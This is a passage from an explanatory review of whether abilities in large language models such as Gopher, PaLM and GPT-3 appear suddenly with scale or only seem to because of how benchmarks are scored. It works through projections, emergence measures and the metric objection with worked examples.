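Rae and colleagues also concluded from BIG-bench that scale makes little difference to mathematical reasoning, naming algebra, arithmetic, mathematics and probabilistic reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the four categories include only three different tasks. One of those tasks, Evaluating Information Essentiality, appears in three of the categories and seems to have only 66 questions.

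MMLU gives a fuller picture of mathematics, where most subjects showed small gains. Between the 7.1B model and Gopher, Elementary Mathematics rose from 26.2% to 33.6% and College Mathematics from 25.0% to 37.0%, while High School Mathematics stayed below chance at 23.7%. Sociology rose from 32.8% to 84.1% over the same range.

Fact-checking shows a similar divide within a single task. In FEVER, models classify claims written from Wikipedia sentences as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the available information. When the prompt included no evidence, larger models were steadily better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, and Gopher did so correctly 78% of the time. The ability to tell refuted claims from unsettled ones stopped improving at about 1B parameters. Rae and colleagues inferred that the larger models knew more facts but did not have a deeper understanding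 of misinformation.

Rae and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and their main measure of gender bias, although the GPT-3 paper had reported early signs of one. All the Gopher models also predicted tweets in African American-aligned English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and the gap did not close as the models grew.

### Two expectations about reasoning

Rae and colleagues concluded from these results that scale seems to "unlock" a large improvement on some tasks. But for certain kinds of mathematical or logical reasoning, they wrote, "it is unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". In the appendix, they added that larger models are "unlikely to spontaneously understand" Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics.

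Rae and colleagues were similarly doubtful that scale would improve common-sense reasoning. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing scored within 1.5 points of one another on two standard tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, even though the largest model was three times the size of the smallest. Larger models might therefore not do much better, though the researchers wanted further investigation before treating this as settled. Different companies built the three models and trained them on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

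The small models' results on RACE would have supported the same pessimism as the forecast about mathematics, which weakens that forecast. Between 417M and 7.1B parameters, a 17-fold increase in size, the RACE-h score rose from 27% to 31%. Somebody who had trained only those models could reasonably have predicted that larger ones were unlikely to learn to answer reading questions, and Gopher's results would have contradicted that prediction. The case for pessimism about algebra is somewhat stronger, because scores stay flat up to 280B and GPT-3 did about as badly. But those scores are near chance level, where they are hard to interpret.

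In their conclusion, Rae and colleagues repeated that performance on tasks involving complex mathematics or logic had improved little up to Gopher's size. They suggested that this might be inherent in training a model to predict text, but they also allowed for the possibility that "new reasoning capabilities will emerge beyond the scale reached here".

The mechanism they had in mind depends on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss can pack the same text into a smaller file. Training favours whatever saves the most bits. Facts are an easy way to save bits, since a model that associates France with Paris saves a little every time the two appear together. Mathematics saves nothing until the model has learned a procedure that works on new problems, and even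 then it saves bits on only a few tokens. A growing model would therefore learn facts before mathematics.

At some size, though, the model would run short of easy facts to learn. Most of the loss it could still remove would be in passages that require reasoning, so its poor reasoning would become the main limit on better compression. Training would then push it towards learning to reason. Test scores would stay flat for a long time and then rise, as they did on RACE, whether or not this was the cause.

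Rae and colleagues gave this idea a single sentence and did not test it. One of their results fits the first half. Among the 20 text-prediction tasks, a collection of mathematics problems was the hardest for Gopher to compress, at 1.14 bits per byte, about three times the figure for computer code. But chat logs from a technical support channel, which involve little mathematical reasoning, came close at 1.09. The team also suspected that the way the model splits numbers into tokens partly explained the mathematics result. Testing the second half would require estimates of how much of the remaining loss is due to failures of reasoning and at what size that share starts to dominate, and the paper gives neither.

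The two expectations are compatible, since something unlikely can still be possible, but they would lead a developer to plan differently. The Gopher paper's conclusion admits, more fully than anything in the GPT-3 paper, that its tests could not settle what a larger model could do. By June 2023 the best score on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, was 69.6%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, though scale was not the only thing that had changed.

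## PaLM: jumps defined as departures from a projection

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, about four months after the Gopher paper. The largest PaLM model was almost twice the size of Gopher and took roughly five times as much compute to train. This account draws on Google's announcement and other publications that report the models' results, not on the PaLM paper itself.

### A straight line for the average

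Narang and Chowdhery's (2022) announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, gives average scores on 58 BIG-bench tasks for PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, a 70B model that DeepMind trained on much more text than Gopher. With five examples in the prompt, the 540B PaLM model beat the average person on these tasks. PaLM's average score rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of model size, as the earlier models' scores had. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that improvements from scale "have not yet plateaued".

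Each equal gain on a line like this takes more compute than the last. According to figures in Wei and colleagues, training the 540B model took 8.7 times as much compute as training the 62B model. Another gain of the same size would need a model of about 4.7 trillion parameters. The line is also based on only three PaLM models.

An average score can rise in a straight line even if single tasks jump, provided they jump at different model sizes. A caption in the announcement mentions scale "unlocking new capabilities" as well as improving performance, but the announcement doesn't call any gain discontinuous or count the tasks that improved suddenly. However, Yitz (2022), in *PaLM*, a wiki entry on the LessWrong forum, reported Google as claiming "discontinuous jumps in capabilities". Clark (2022), in *Import AI 291*, a newsletter on AI research, used a similar heading and described the new capabilities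 as sudden and "hitherto unanticipated". That description implies both that the gains were steep and that people didn't expect them, and the second claim requires some statement of what people should have expected.

### Working out a projection

In the PaLM paper, a jump is a score far above the one expected from a log-linear projection. The projection is a straight line drawn through a task's scores at two smaller model sizes, with size on a logarithmic axis, and extended to the largest model.

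Suppose that the 8B model scores 10 on some task and the 62B model scores 25. (These scores are invented.) The first step multiplies the size by 7.75 and the second by 8.71, so the second step is slightly longer on a logarithmic axis. The ratio of the two lengths is log(8.71) / log(7.75), or about 1.057. The projection is therefore

projected score at 540B = 25 + 1.057 × (25 − 10) ≈ 41

If the 540B model scores 80, it exceeds the projection by 39 points. Using training compute instead of model size gives the same answer, because Google trained all three models on the same 780 billion tokens.

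Unlike a bare report of a steep rise, a comparison with a projection accounts for the earlier trend and for unequal gaps between model sizes. In Gopher's BIG-bench results, for example, scores on General Knowledge and Figure of Speech Detection each rose about 40 points between 7.1B and 280B parameters. On General Knowledge, Gopher scored 94%, close to the 91% projected by a line through the 1.4B and 7.1B scores. On Figure of Speech Detection, it scored 53%, far above the 21% projected in the same way.

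The method is less useful for tasks that improve early. If the two smaller models scored 20% and 60%, the projection would be 102%, which no model could exceed. Large upward departures are therefore possible only on tasks where the smaller models made little progress or still had plenty of room to improve.

### Tasks that took off at 540B

In a follow-up study at Google, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) picked 21 BIG-bench tasks. They looked for tasks on which PaLM's score stayed fairly flat between 8B and 62B and then rose suddenly at 540B, but also included some that the 540B model could barely do. The table gives the 540B model's scores, in per cent, on nine of the 21 tasks, with five examples in the prompt.

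| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| CRASS AI | Say what would have happened in a changed situation | 97.7 |
| Logical Sequence | Find the right order for a list of items | 92.3 |
| English Proverbs | Match a short story to a proverb | 91.2 |
| Understanding Fables | Identify the moral of a story | 75.7 |
| VitaminC | Check a claim against evidence | 70.2 |
| Navigate | Say whether a set of directions leads back to the start | 55.3 |
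| Hyperbaton | Choose the natural order of adjectives | 54.2 |
| Geometric Shapes | Name a shape from the code that draws it | 44.0 |
| Physics Questions | Solve physics problems | 7.6 |

English Proverbs and Logical Sequence are clear cases of a late rise, since with scores above 90% they can't have been included as tasks the model could barely do. Tay and colleagues plot the smaller models' scores but print numbers only for the largest, so their table doesn't give the exact departures. Where the two smaller models score about the same, however, the projection stays near that score, and almost all of the largest model's gain counts as a departure.

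Tay and colleagues say PaLM struggled with Navigate, Hyperbaton and Geometric Shapes. Navigate has only two possible answers, so a score of 55.3% is close to guessing. Yet Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, lists Hyperbaton and Geometric Shapes among the tasks on which a model first beat chance at PaLM's largest size. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can beat chance and still do badly. A task can therefore meet Wei's criterion with a gain too modest to be a large departure from a projection.

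Wei's list also includes Temporal Sequences, the task on which Gopher scored lowest of the models in its family. Concluding from Gopher's result that scale doesn't help with that task would have been wrong, or at least premature. PaLM's training data and design also differed from Gopher's, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

Wei and colleagues found dozens of other BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. These often involved abstract reasoning, such as chess or difficult mathematics. Visual reasoning had the largest share of such tasks (8 of 13), which is unsurprising for models trained on text.

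### A break or a bend

A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit can't show whether a straight line suits the task. An S-shaped curve is at least as reasonable for a score that has to stay between 0 and 100%. A standard S-curve (the logistic function) through the invented scores of 10 and 25 reaches about 52 at 540B, which reduces the gap between the projection and the score of 80 from 39 points to 28. An S-curve with a floor of 8.6% instead of zero passes through all three scores. The same scores could therefore come from a sudden break in the trend or from a smooth bend, and telling which would require scores from models of intermediate size.

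Results on Word-in-Context, the test of word meanings that GPT-3 failed, can partly substitute for those missing models. It isn't a BIG-bench task, but Wei and colleagues present it as a jump between PaLM 62B and 540B. Tay and colleagues also tested the 540B model partway through its training, with no examples in the prompt. It scored 50.8% after 182 billion tokens, 53.8% after 329 billion and 59.1% after all 780 billion, where guessing would give 50%. At the first test, it had already used about twice the compute of the finished 62B model. From then on, its score rose by roughly 4 points for each doubling of compute. These scores look more like a gradual rise than a jump, although a half-trained large model isn't equivalent to a fully trained smaller one, and differences of a few points could partly be noise.

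Sampling error is another problem, because the calculation magnifies it. The score at 62B is used twice, as the starting point and in the slope, so an error of one point there moves the projection by about two. If the three scores have independent sampling errors of the same size, the error in the departure is 2.5 times as large. For the invented scores, the 39-point departure would have a standard error of about 14 points on a test with 55 questions, which appears to be the length of Figure of Speech Detection, and about 3 points on a test with 1,000. Someone who searches well over a hundred tasks for the largest departures will also pick out some that are large partly by luck.

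The two-point method generally predicted PaLM's BIG-bench results poorly. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, compared each task's gain from 8B to 62B with its gain from 62B to 540B. The first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second. If every task had followed its own straight line, the second gain would always have been 1.057 times the first. One task, apparently Auto Debugging, improved sharply between 8B and 62B and then slipped slightly at 540B, so its projection was far too high. If tasks often miss their projections in both directions, a score above the line is weaker evidence of something special about that task.

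Readers of the post disputed how much the 4% meant. Random error in the 62B score should make the two gains negatively correlated, because a lucky score makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller. The post's author argued that noise alone therefore couldn't produce a correlation near zero. A commenter replied that some real persistence in the gains must then be offsetting the noise. Another thought that PaLM's gains did show a positive correlation, especially when measured by error rate. These objections cast doubt on the 4% as a measure of how unpredictable the tasks were, but they don't show that a straight line reliably forecasts the score on any one task.

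### Moving a jump with more training

Tay and colleagues also showed that the model size at which performance on a task rises sharply depends on the training method. They trained each PaLM model a little longer on the same data with different objectives, including filling in gaps in a text. They also let the model use the words on both sides of each word in the prompt, whereas PaLM could use only those before it. The extra training added 0.16% to the 540B model's training tokens. They called the resulting models U-PaLM.

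On CRASS AI, VitaminC and a task about odd metaphors, U-PaLM's steep rise began at 62B instead of 540B. On Navigate and Geometric Shapes, even the 8B version of U-PaLM outscored the original 540B model. At 540B, the VitaminC scores were fairly close, at 70.2% for PaLM and 73.9% for U-PaLM. A higher score at 62B raises the projection for 540B, so a similar score at that size departs from it much less. The size of a jump therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

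U-PaLM's results, particularly on ANLI, also support Brown and colleagues' guess that GPT-3 did badly at comparing two passages because it read only from left to right. After the extra training, the 540B model's score rose from 45.7% to 57.0% on the third round of ANLI and from 59.1% to 62.2% on Word-in-Context. These results don't isolate the effect of reading in both directions, because the training exercises changed at the same time.

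### What Google expected from larger models

Narang and Chowdhery described their BIG-bench tests as probing "emerging and future capabilities", but they didn't name any ability that a larger model would gain or give a size at which one would appear. They wrote in general terms that PaLM prepared the way for more capable models, which would combine greater scale with new designs and training methods.

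PaLM's 540B model solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, against a previous best of 55%. It used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show written steps before each answer. Narang and Chowdhery again gave scale only part of the credit, alongside the prompting, and suspected that splitting numbers into single digits had helped too. Rae and colleagues had doubted that scale *alone* would produce breakthroughs in mathematical reasoning, and this result doesn't contradict them. But it shows that the flat scores in the Gopher paper were a poor basis for predicting what larger models could do with better prompts.

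Training on more text could also raise the scores of a model PaLM's size. Clark pointed out that Chinchilla had beaten Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text, and suggested that a model like PaLM would improve with much more data. Tay and colleagues thought the 540B model still had significant room to improve when its training stopped.

Google researchers were more explicit about new abilities later in 2022. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models still couldn't do "prime candidates for future emergence". They added that hardware limits might stop scaling before some abilities appeared, and that tasks very unlike the training data might never improve. An ability could also appear and then level off below a useful standard, they wrote. In November, Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, still treated it as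 an open question whether further scaling would produce new abilities.

Wei wrote more confidently in his own list, taking the existing examples to imply that further scaling would produce more. This is also a projection, based on the number of tasks on which performance had already jumped. It gives some reason to expect more surprises from larger models, but it doesn't identify which of the tasks with flat performance will improve or how large a model each would need.

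## The case that the jumps are real and hard to foresee

OpenAI, DeepMind and Google each reported steep gains within a single model family. In 2022 other researchers combined these observations into a general thesis that overall performance improves predictably with scale, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly, at model sizes nobody can predict.

### A smooth average with abrupt parts

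In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that a large model's loss follows a scaling law, but its specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". They addressed policymakers as well as engineers. They worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, and several, including Brown and Kaplan, had worked on GPT-3.

Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that smooth improvement in loss can hide larger changes in particular abilities. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. The analogy shows how abilities can jump while the average changes smoothly, but it gives no reason to expect a jump on any given task. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that it was unclear when or why jumps happen.

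Their three examples were GPT-3's three-digit addition, Gopher's MMLU scores, and short computer programs written by Google models. The share of these programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% at 68B parameters to 13% at 138B, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

This third example is the weakest. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the source of the data, gives two scores for the same models. The share of problems that a model solved in at least one attempt rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Ganguli and colleagues used the other score, the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was less predictable.

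The two scores can look very different. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each problem and its chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to 1%. The share of successful attempts rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the chance of at least one success goes from 10% to 63%. Even the rise from 6% to 13% is about what one would expect if the share of successful attempts grew in proportion to model size, since the larger model is twice as big. A score that grows this way looks flat for a long time, because a model a hundred times smaller than the one that scored 6% would score 0.06%.

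Ganguli and colleagues were mainly concerned with what jumps mean for safety. Addition is harmless, but a harmful ability might appear just as suddenly, and tests on a smaller model would then miss it. Because a model's loss is predictable, a company can estimate what a given improvement will cost, which makes larger models a safer investment. Developers therefore have good reason to build models without knowing in advance which abilities they will have. At the time, there were no standards for deploying such models safely.

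To test a different kind of surprise, they also gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. They thought no language model should do this task. The largest model, with 52B parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm designed for the purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

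Accuracy rose with model size, and the racial disparity grew smoothly from about 12B parameters, so this result was not a jump. People didn't know about the ability because they hadn't tested for it. A developer can discover an ability like this by testing the finished model, if someone thinks of the right question. A jump causes problems earlier, when the developer has only smaller models to test.

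### Putting a number on suddenness

In June 2022, Srivastava and colleagues' BIG-bench paper introduced two measures of the shape of a scaling curve, called linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference in score between two neighbouring model sizes. I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the smaller of the two models got the highest score. One huge step greatly raises the mean but barely affects the median, so a curve that is flat and then jumps has low linearity and very high breakthroughness. The next table shows both measures for four sets of GPT-3's few-shot scores. With eight models, the highest possible linearity is 7.

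| Task | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.1 | 33 |
| Three-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |
| Reversing a word | 4.2 | 8 |

The measures clearly separate TriviaQA from three-digit addition, but they have odd features. Reversing a word, which no GPT-3 model could do, gets a higher breakthroughness than TriviaQA because the formula ignores how large the gain was. The score of 321 depends on a median step of 0.25 points, or five problems in 2,000, and would halve if that step were twice as large. Both formulas use only the order of the model sizes, so GPT-3's final fourteenfold increase counts the same as a doubling. A high breakthroughness also describes a curve after the fact, so it doesn't show that anyone's forecast was wrong.

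*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists figure-of-speech detection, chemical element identification and a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks with high breakthroughness. Figure-of-speech detection also had the largest relative gain in the Gopher family, so its late rise was not due to how one family was trained.

Wei and colleagues inspected the curves and listed the tasks that improved smoothly, including general knowledge, answering questions from a database of facts, unit conversion and simple arithmetic. Many of these depend on facts or patterns that a model can pick up one at a time, though the list also includes counting objects and tracking the state of a chess game. It also includes the chemical elements task, which the BIG-bench measure had put at the sudden end of the range.

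The BIG-bench paper (Srivastava et al.) also warned that abrupt gains became gradual when measured with finer metrics that give partial credit. It therefore supports both sides of the later dispute.

### The survey that named emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different". In their version, a change in quantity produces a qualitative change in behaviour. They compared it to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. For tasks with examples in the prompt, they called an ability emergent if scores stayed near random until models reached a certain size and then rose well above random.

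They also counted a prompting or training technique as emergent if it didn't help, or did harm, until the model was large enough. The next table gives some of their thresholds, with compute in arithmetic operations.

| Ability or technique | First model to show it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Working through 8-digit addition in written steps, after extra training | LaMDA 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
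| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics problems | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word-in-Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last threshold is about 28,000 times the first, so no single size separates models with emergent abilities from those without. Thresholds also differed between model families. On BIG-bench arithmetic, accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3 and about 10²³ for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues therefore wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of that ability.

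The survey "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a list of all 210 BIG-bench tasks, which two of its authors sorted by hand. They labelled 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to size. Emergence was the most common pattern, at just under a third of the tasks, though the labels depend on what counts as near random. TruthfulQA is one of the survey's main examples, but its BIG-bench version is listed among the tasks on which performance did not depend on scale.

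If emergent tasks had something in common, a forecaster could look for it in new tasks. Wei and colleagues checked the keywords attached to each task and found no clear trend. Analogical reasoning had the highest share of emergent tasks, but logical and causal reasoning did not stand out, and arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. On MMLU, performance jumped most in the social sciences and humanities and least in science and mathematics.

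### The metric objection

Wei and colleagues raised the measurement objection themselves, writing that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They considered this at best an incomplete explanation and gave several reasons.

Many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, where the model doesn't have to produce a long string. This is weaker evidence that the jumps are real than it seems, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also all-or-nothing. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 24% gets no credit if it still gives another option a higher probability.

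They also rescored three free-answer tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly matching the correct text. The jump appeared on every metric. This is better evidence, although it covers only three tasks and these metrics work better for sentences than for numbers. Finally, they argued that scoring only the last answer of a multi-step problem can't explain why the intermediate steps also improve suddenly.

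On the three free-answer tasks in this test, loss fell steadily with scale among the smaller models, then fell faster at about the size where scores began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss at first fell for right and wrong options alike, and scores rose when the two losses began to diverge. Some of the sharp rise in scores therefore seems to reflect a change in the models, even though the earlier flat scores hid real progress.

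*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), a study of Meta's OPT models, found a similar divergence on six BIG-bench tasks with breakthrough curves. For the 30B and 175B models, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen once perplexity on general text fell below 8, and accuracy rose sharply. Yet accuracy on these tasks grew smoothly over training, passing through scores between those of the finished models. The researchers still found it challenging to predict the learning curve of a specific task.

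More recent evidence that some jumps are real comes from training many models of the same size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose fairly gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could get a jump or a smooth curve depending on the seed.

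The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found a similar split on MMLU after resetting the final layers of a 0.5B language model 80 times and retraining it each time. But that split was mostly between models that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and models that had not. Training a model like GPT-3 hundreds of times would cost too much, so nobody knows how far the finding applies at that size.

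### Word-in-Context

Wei and colleagues trace the history of one task, Word-in-Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance, scoring 48.6% with one example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues suggested that a bidirectional model might do better than one that reads only from left to right. Chinchilla, with nearly twice GPT-3's training compute, also failed with one example. A reader of these results could reasonably have concluded that left-to-right models would never learn the task.

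PaLM is the same type of model as GPT-3, and its 540B version, trained with about eight times as much compute, beat chance when given one example. Scale was enough, without the design change Brown and colleagues had proposed. Wei and colleagues used this result to argue that scale can unlock abilities unpredictably. It at least shows that flat scores are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

The rise was less sudden than their account suggests. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which came out a little over two months before PaLM, gives scores for another large left-to-right model. That model scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. These scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 638. With that many questions, the sampling error is about two points, so the last score is clearly above chance.

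GPT-3's few-shot score in the same comparison was 55.3%. Wei and colleagues discounted that result because it did not seem to come from scale and did not hold up on the official test set. The Megatron-Turing score may deserve similar caution, but it suggests that the apparent starting point depends on the number of examples. The half-trained PaLM model had also improved gradually. Wei and Tay's claim that no model improved smoothly on this task now looks too strong. All these scores were well below the 77.9% of a specially trained model.

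### Counting 137 abilities

Wei later published a list of 137 emergent abilities, consisting of 125 tasks and 12 strategies. A task qualified if small models scored at chance and large ones well above it, and a prompting strategy qualified if it worked only in sufficiently large models. The tasks include 67 from BIG-bench, 51 MMLU subjects and 7 from individual papers. Several of the strategies involve extra training.

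The entries are far from independent. The MMLU subjects share one format, so a model that learns to match answers to letters could improve on dozens of them at once. Forty-four of the 51 subjects first appear at Chinchilla's 70B model, and the next model down in that family is a tenth the size. Counting MMLU once would reduce the total to 87, but the list would still support the same general point.

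Some entries are also weak evidence about the effect of size. Three BIG-bench tasks first appear at PaLM 8B, the smallest model in its family, so no smaller PaLM model had failed at them. They qualified because earlier models from other families had failed, including GPT-3 models more than twenty times larger, so those three are more naturally explained by differences in data or design. Entries also didn't need to contradict a forecast, so the list counts late rises above chance rather than failures of prediction.

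### Absent from small models, but unpredictable?

Wei and colleagues claim that extrapolating from smaller models can't predict an emergent ability. That claim is safe if it means only that extending a flat line won't predict one. Wei and Tay went further and called a task emergent when performance on it "unpredictably surges" at a certain scale. That makes unpredictability part of the definition, but researchers ought to test for it.

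The argument has a gap, because an ability missing from the smaller models might still be predictable to someone with the right evidence. In the comparison with phase transitions, water heated from 20°C to 90°C shows no sign of boiling, but someone who knows how other samples behaved, or has a theory of liquids, can predict that it will boil and at what temperature.

In 2022, there was little evidence for predicting when language models would gain new abilities. GPT-3's arithmetic results made it reasonable to expect that another model family would learn to add at some size, but a forecast of the compute needed could easily have been wrong by a factor of five. The type of task was little help in predicting jumps, and nobody had a theory of why they happen. Forecasts could also fail when progress was visible, since PaLM's early gains on BIG-bench tasks were a poor guide to its later ones.

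Most of the evidence for unpredictability was also retrospective. Researchers looked at finished curves and judged that the smaller models' scores had shown no sign of the jumps. They had rarely written down forecasts beforehand. On MMLU, Hypermind's forecasters had done so, and their predictions were much closer to Gopher's score than a straight-line extrapolation was. These results support the claim that people did not foresee many jumps and had no reliable method for doing so, but not the claim that no method could work.

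Chance in training is a better argument for a lasting limit on prediction. If the random seed partly determines whether a model of a given size learns a skill, even an ideal forecaster can give only a probability.

Ganguli and colleagues' point about safety does not depend on the stronger claim. A developer without a tested way to forecast an ability can't treat its absence in a small model as evidence that a larger one will lack it, so the developer has to test the larger model before releasing it.

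## The case that the jumps come from measurement

Wei and colleagues allowed that scoring rules might explain part of emergence, and other researchers think they explain most of it. On this view, a model improves steadily as it grows, but its early progress doesn't show up in the score, so the improvement looks sudden. OpenAI published evidence for this view in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper.

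### One multiplication problem

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues mostly studied models of images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). In an appendix, they asked the GPT-3 family of models "What is 6 times 4?" and plotted the probability that each model gave to different numbers. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew.

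The kind of answer also changed with model size. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to 6 and 4. Somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, which suggests they had learned that the question was about multiplication. The largest chose 24 with confidence. Answers about the first two presidents of the United States changed in a similar way. Mid-sized models answered "George Washington" for both, and only the larger ones distinguished between the two. Henighan and colleagues called these stages "phases of learning".

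Two or three questions are weak evidence about arithmetic in general, and a model could easily have memorised 6 times 4. Still, the plots show that loss can change smoothly across a set of models even as the kind of answer they give changes. Henighan and colleagues speculated that many capabilities might "simply lie on a spectrum that can be continuously unlocked" by scale.

The BIG-bench paper then warned about coarse metrics in 2022. In April 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University turned the idea into a general argument with testable predictions. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

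### How exact match bends a smooth curve

Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability placed on the right token, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. An answer of k tokens passes exact match only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^k

For a four-token answer, a per-token accuracy p of 0.5 gives a score of 6%, 0.8 gives 41% and 0.95 gives 81%. The second rise in p is half the size of the first but adds more points to the score. The average number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), falls from 2 to 0.8 to 0.2, in proportion to the change in p.

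The next table applies the formula to an invented model family in which every tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Exact match, four tokens | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| 1B | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| 10B | 0.5 | 0.61 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100B | 0.25 | 0.78 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1,000B | 0.125 | 0.88 | 61% | 0.5 |

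The loss follows a single power law across all model sizes, but exact-match accuracy stays close to zero up to 1B parameters and then climbs. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model onward. When answers are longer, exact-match accuracy starts to climb at a larger model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's independence assumption is false, and they describe one step of their derivation as an approximation "that would make most mathematicians cry". The steepness comes from that assumption. If a model instead got either every digit of a sum right or every digit wrong, exact match would equal p. Real models presumably fall between these two cases.

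The invented curve is also much gentler than GPT-3's. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13B parameters to 80% at 175B. For the formula to give those two scores, the loss on the answers would have to fall about elevenfold while the model grew thirteenfold. GPT-3's loss on ordinary text fell by less than a fifth over that range. Exact match can exaggerate a rise, but it doesn't explain why the models got better at these tokens so fast.

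### The threshold in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions don't require the model to produce a long string, so a different mechanism would have to explain jumps on them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers usually score these questions. They take the probability the model gives each option, ignore every other possible continuation, and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. They then check whether the right option has the highest probability.

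With two options, the threshold for credit is a probability of one half. A model that moves from 45% to 55% on the right option goes from no credit to full credit, but a further rise to 95% earns nothing more. With four options, the threshold also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option 40% scores a point if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has all of the remaining 60%.

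The Brier score has no threshold. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. In the two-option example, it falls from 0.605 to 0.405 to 0.005 as the right option's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.95, so it reflects both improvements.

A threshold on each question makes the whole accuracy curve jump only if many questions cross their thresholds within a narrow range of model sizes. If they cross at many different sizes, accuracy climbs gradually. Many questions could cross together if the models give the options nearly equal probabilities, so that a small improvement makes many answers correct at once. They could also cross together because a larger model learns something that all the questions require, such as how to match an answer to its letter. In that case the jump reflects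 a change in the model, even though the threshold makes it sharper.

### Scores too low to register

A short test can make a weak model look incapable. With n questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/n. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A model five times as accurate still has a 61% chance of scoring zero, so the test usually won't show the improvement.

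This explanation doesn't fit GPT-3's arithmetic results very well, because Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each task and recorded scores as low as 0.15%. It is more plausible for the shortest BIG-bench tasks. Figure of Speech Detection appears to have 55 questions, so it can only measure accuracy in steps of about 1.8 percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues add a third factor, the wide gaps between the largest models. They argue that the three factors together can fully explain sharp and unpredictable changes.

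### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Four sizes were publicly available: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

If the jumps come from measurement, a score with partial credit should improve smoothly with model size, and a larger test should show that the small models score above zero. Longer answers should also lower exact match roughly as p^k implies, where p is the chance of getting each token right and k is the number of tokens.

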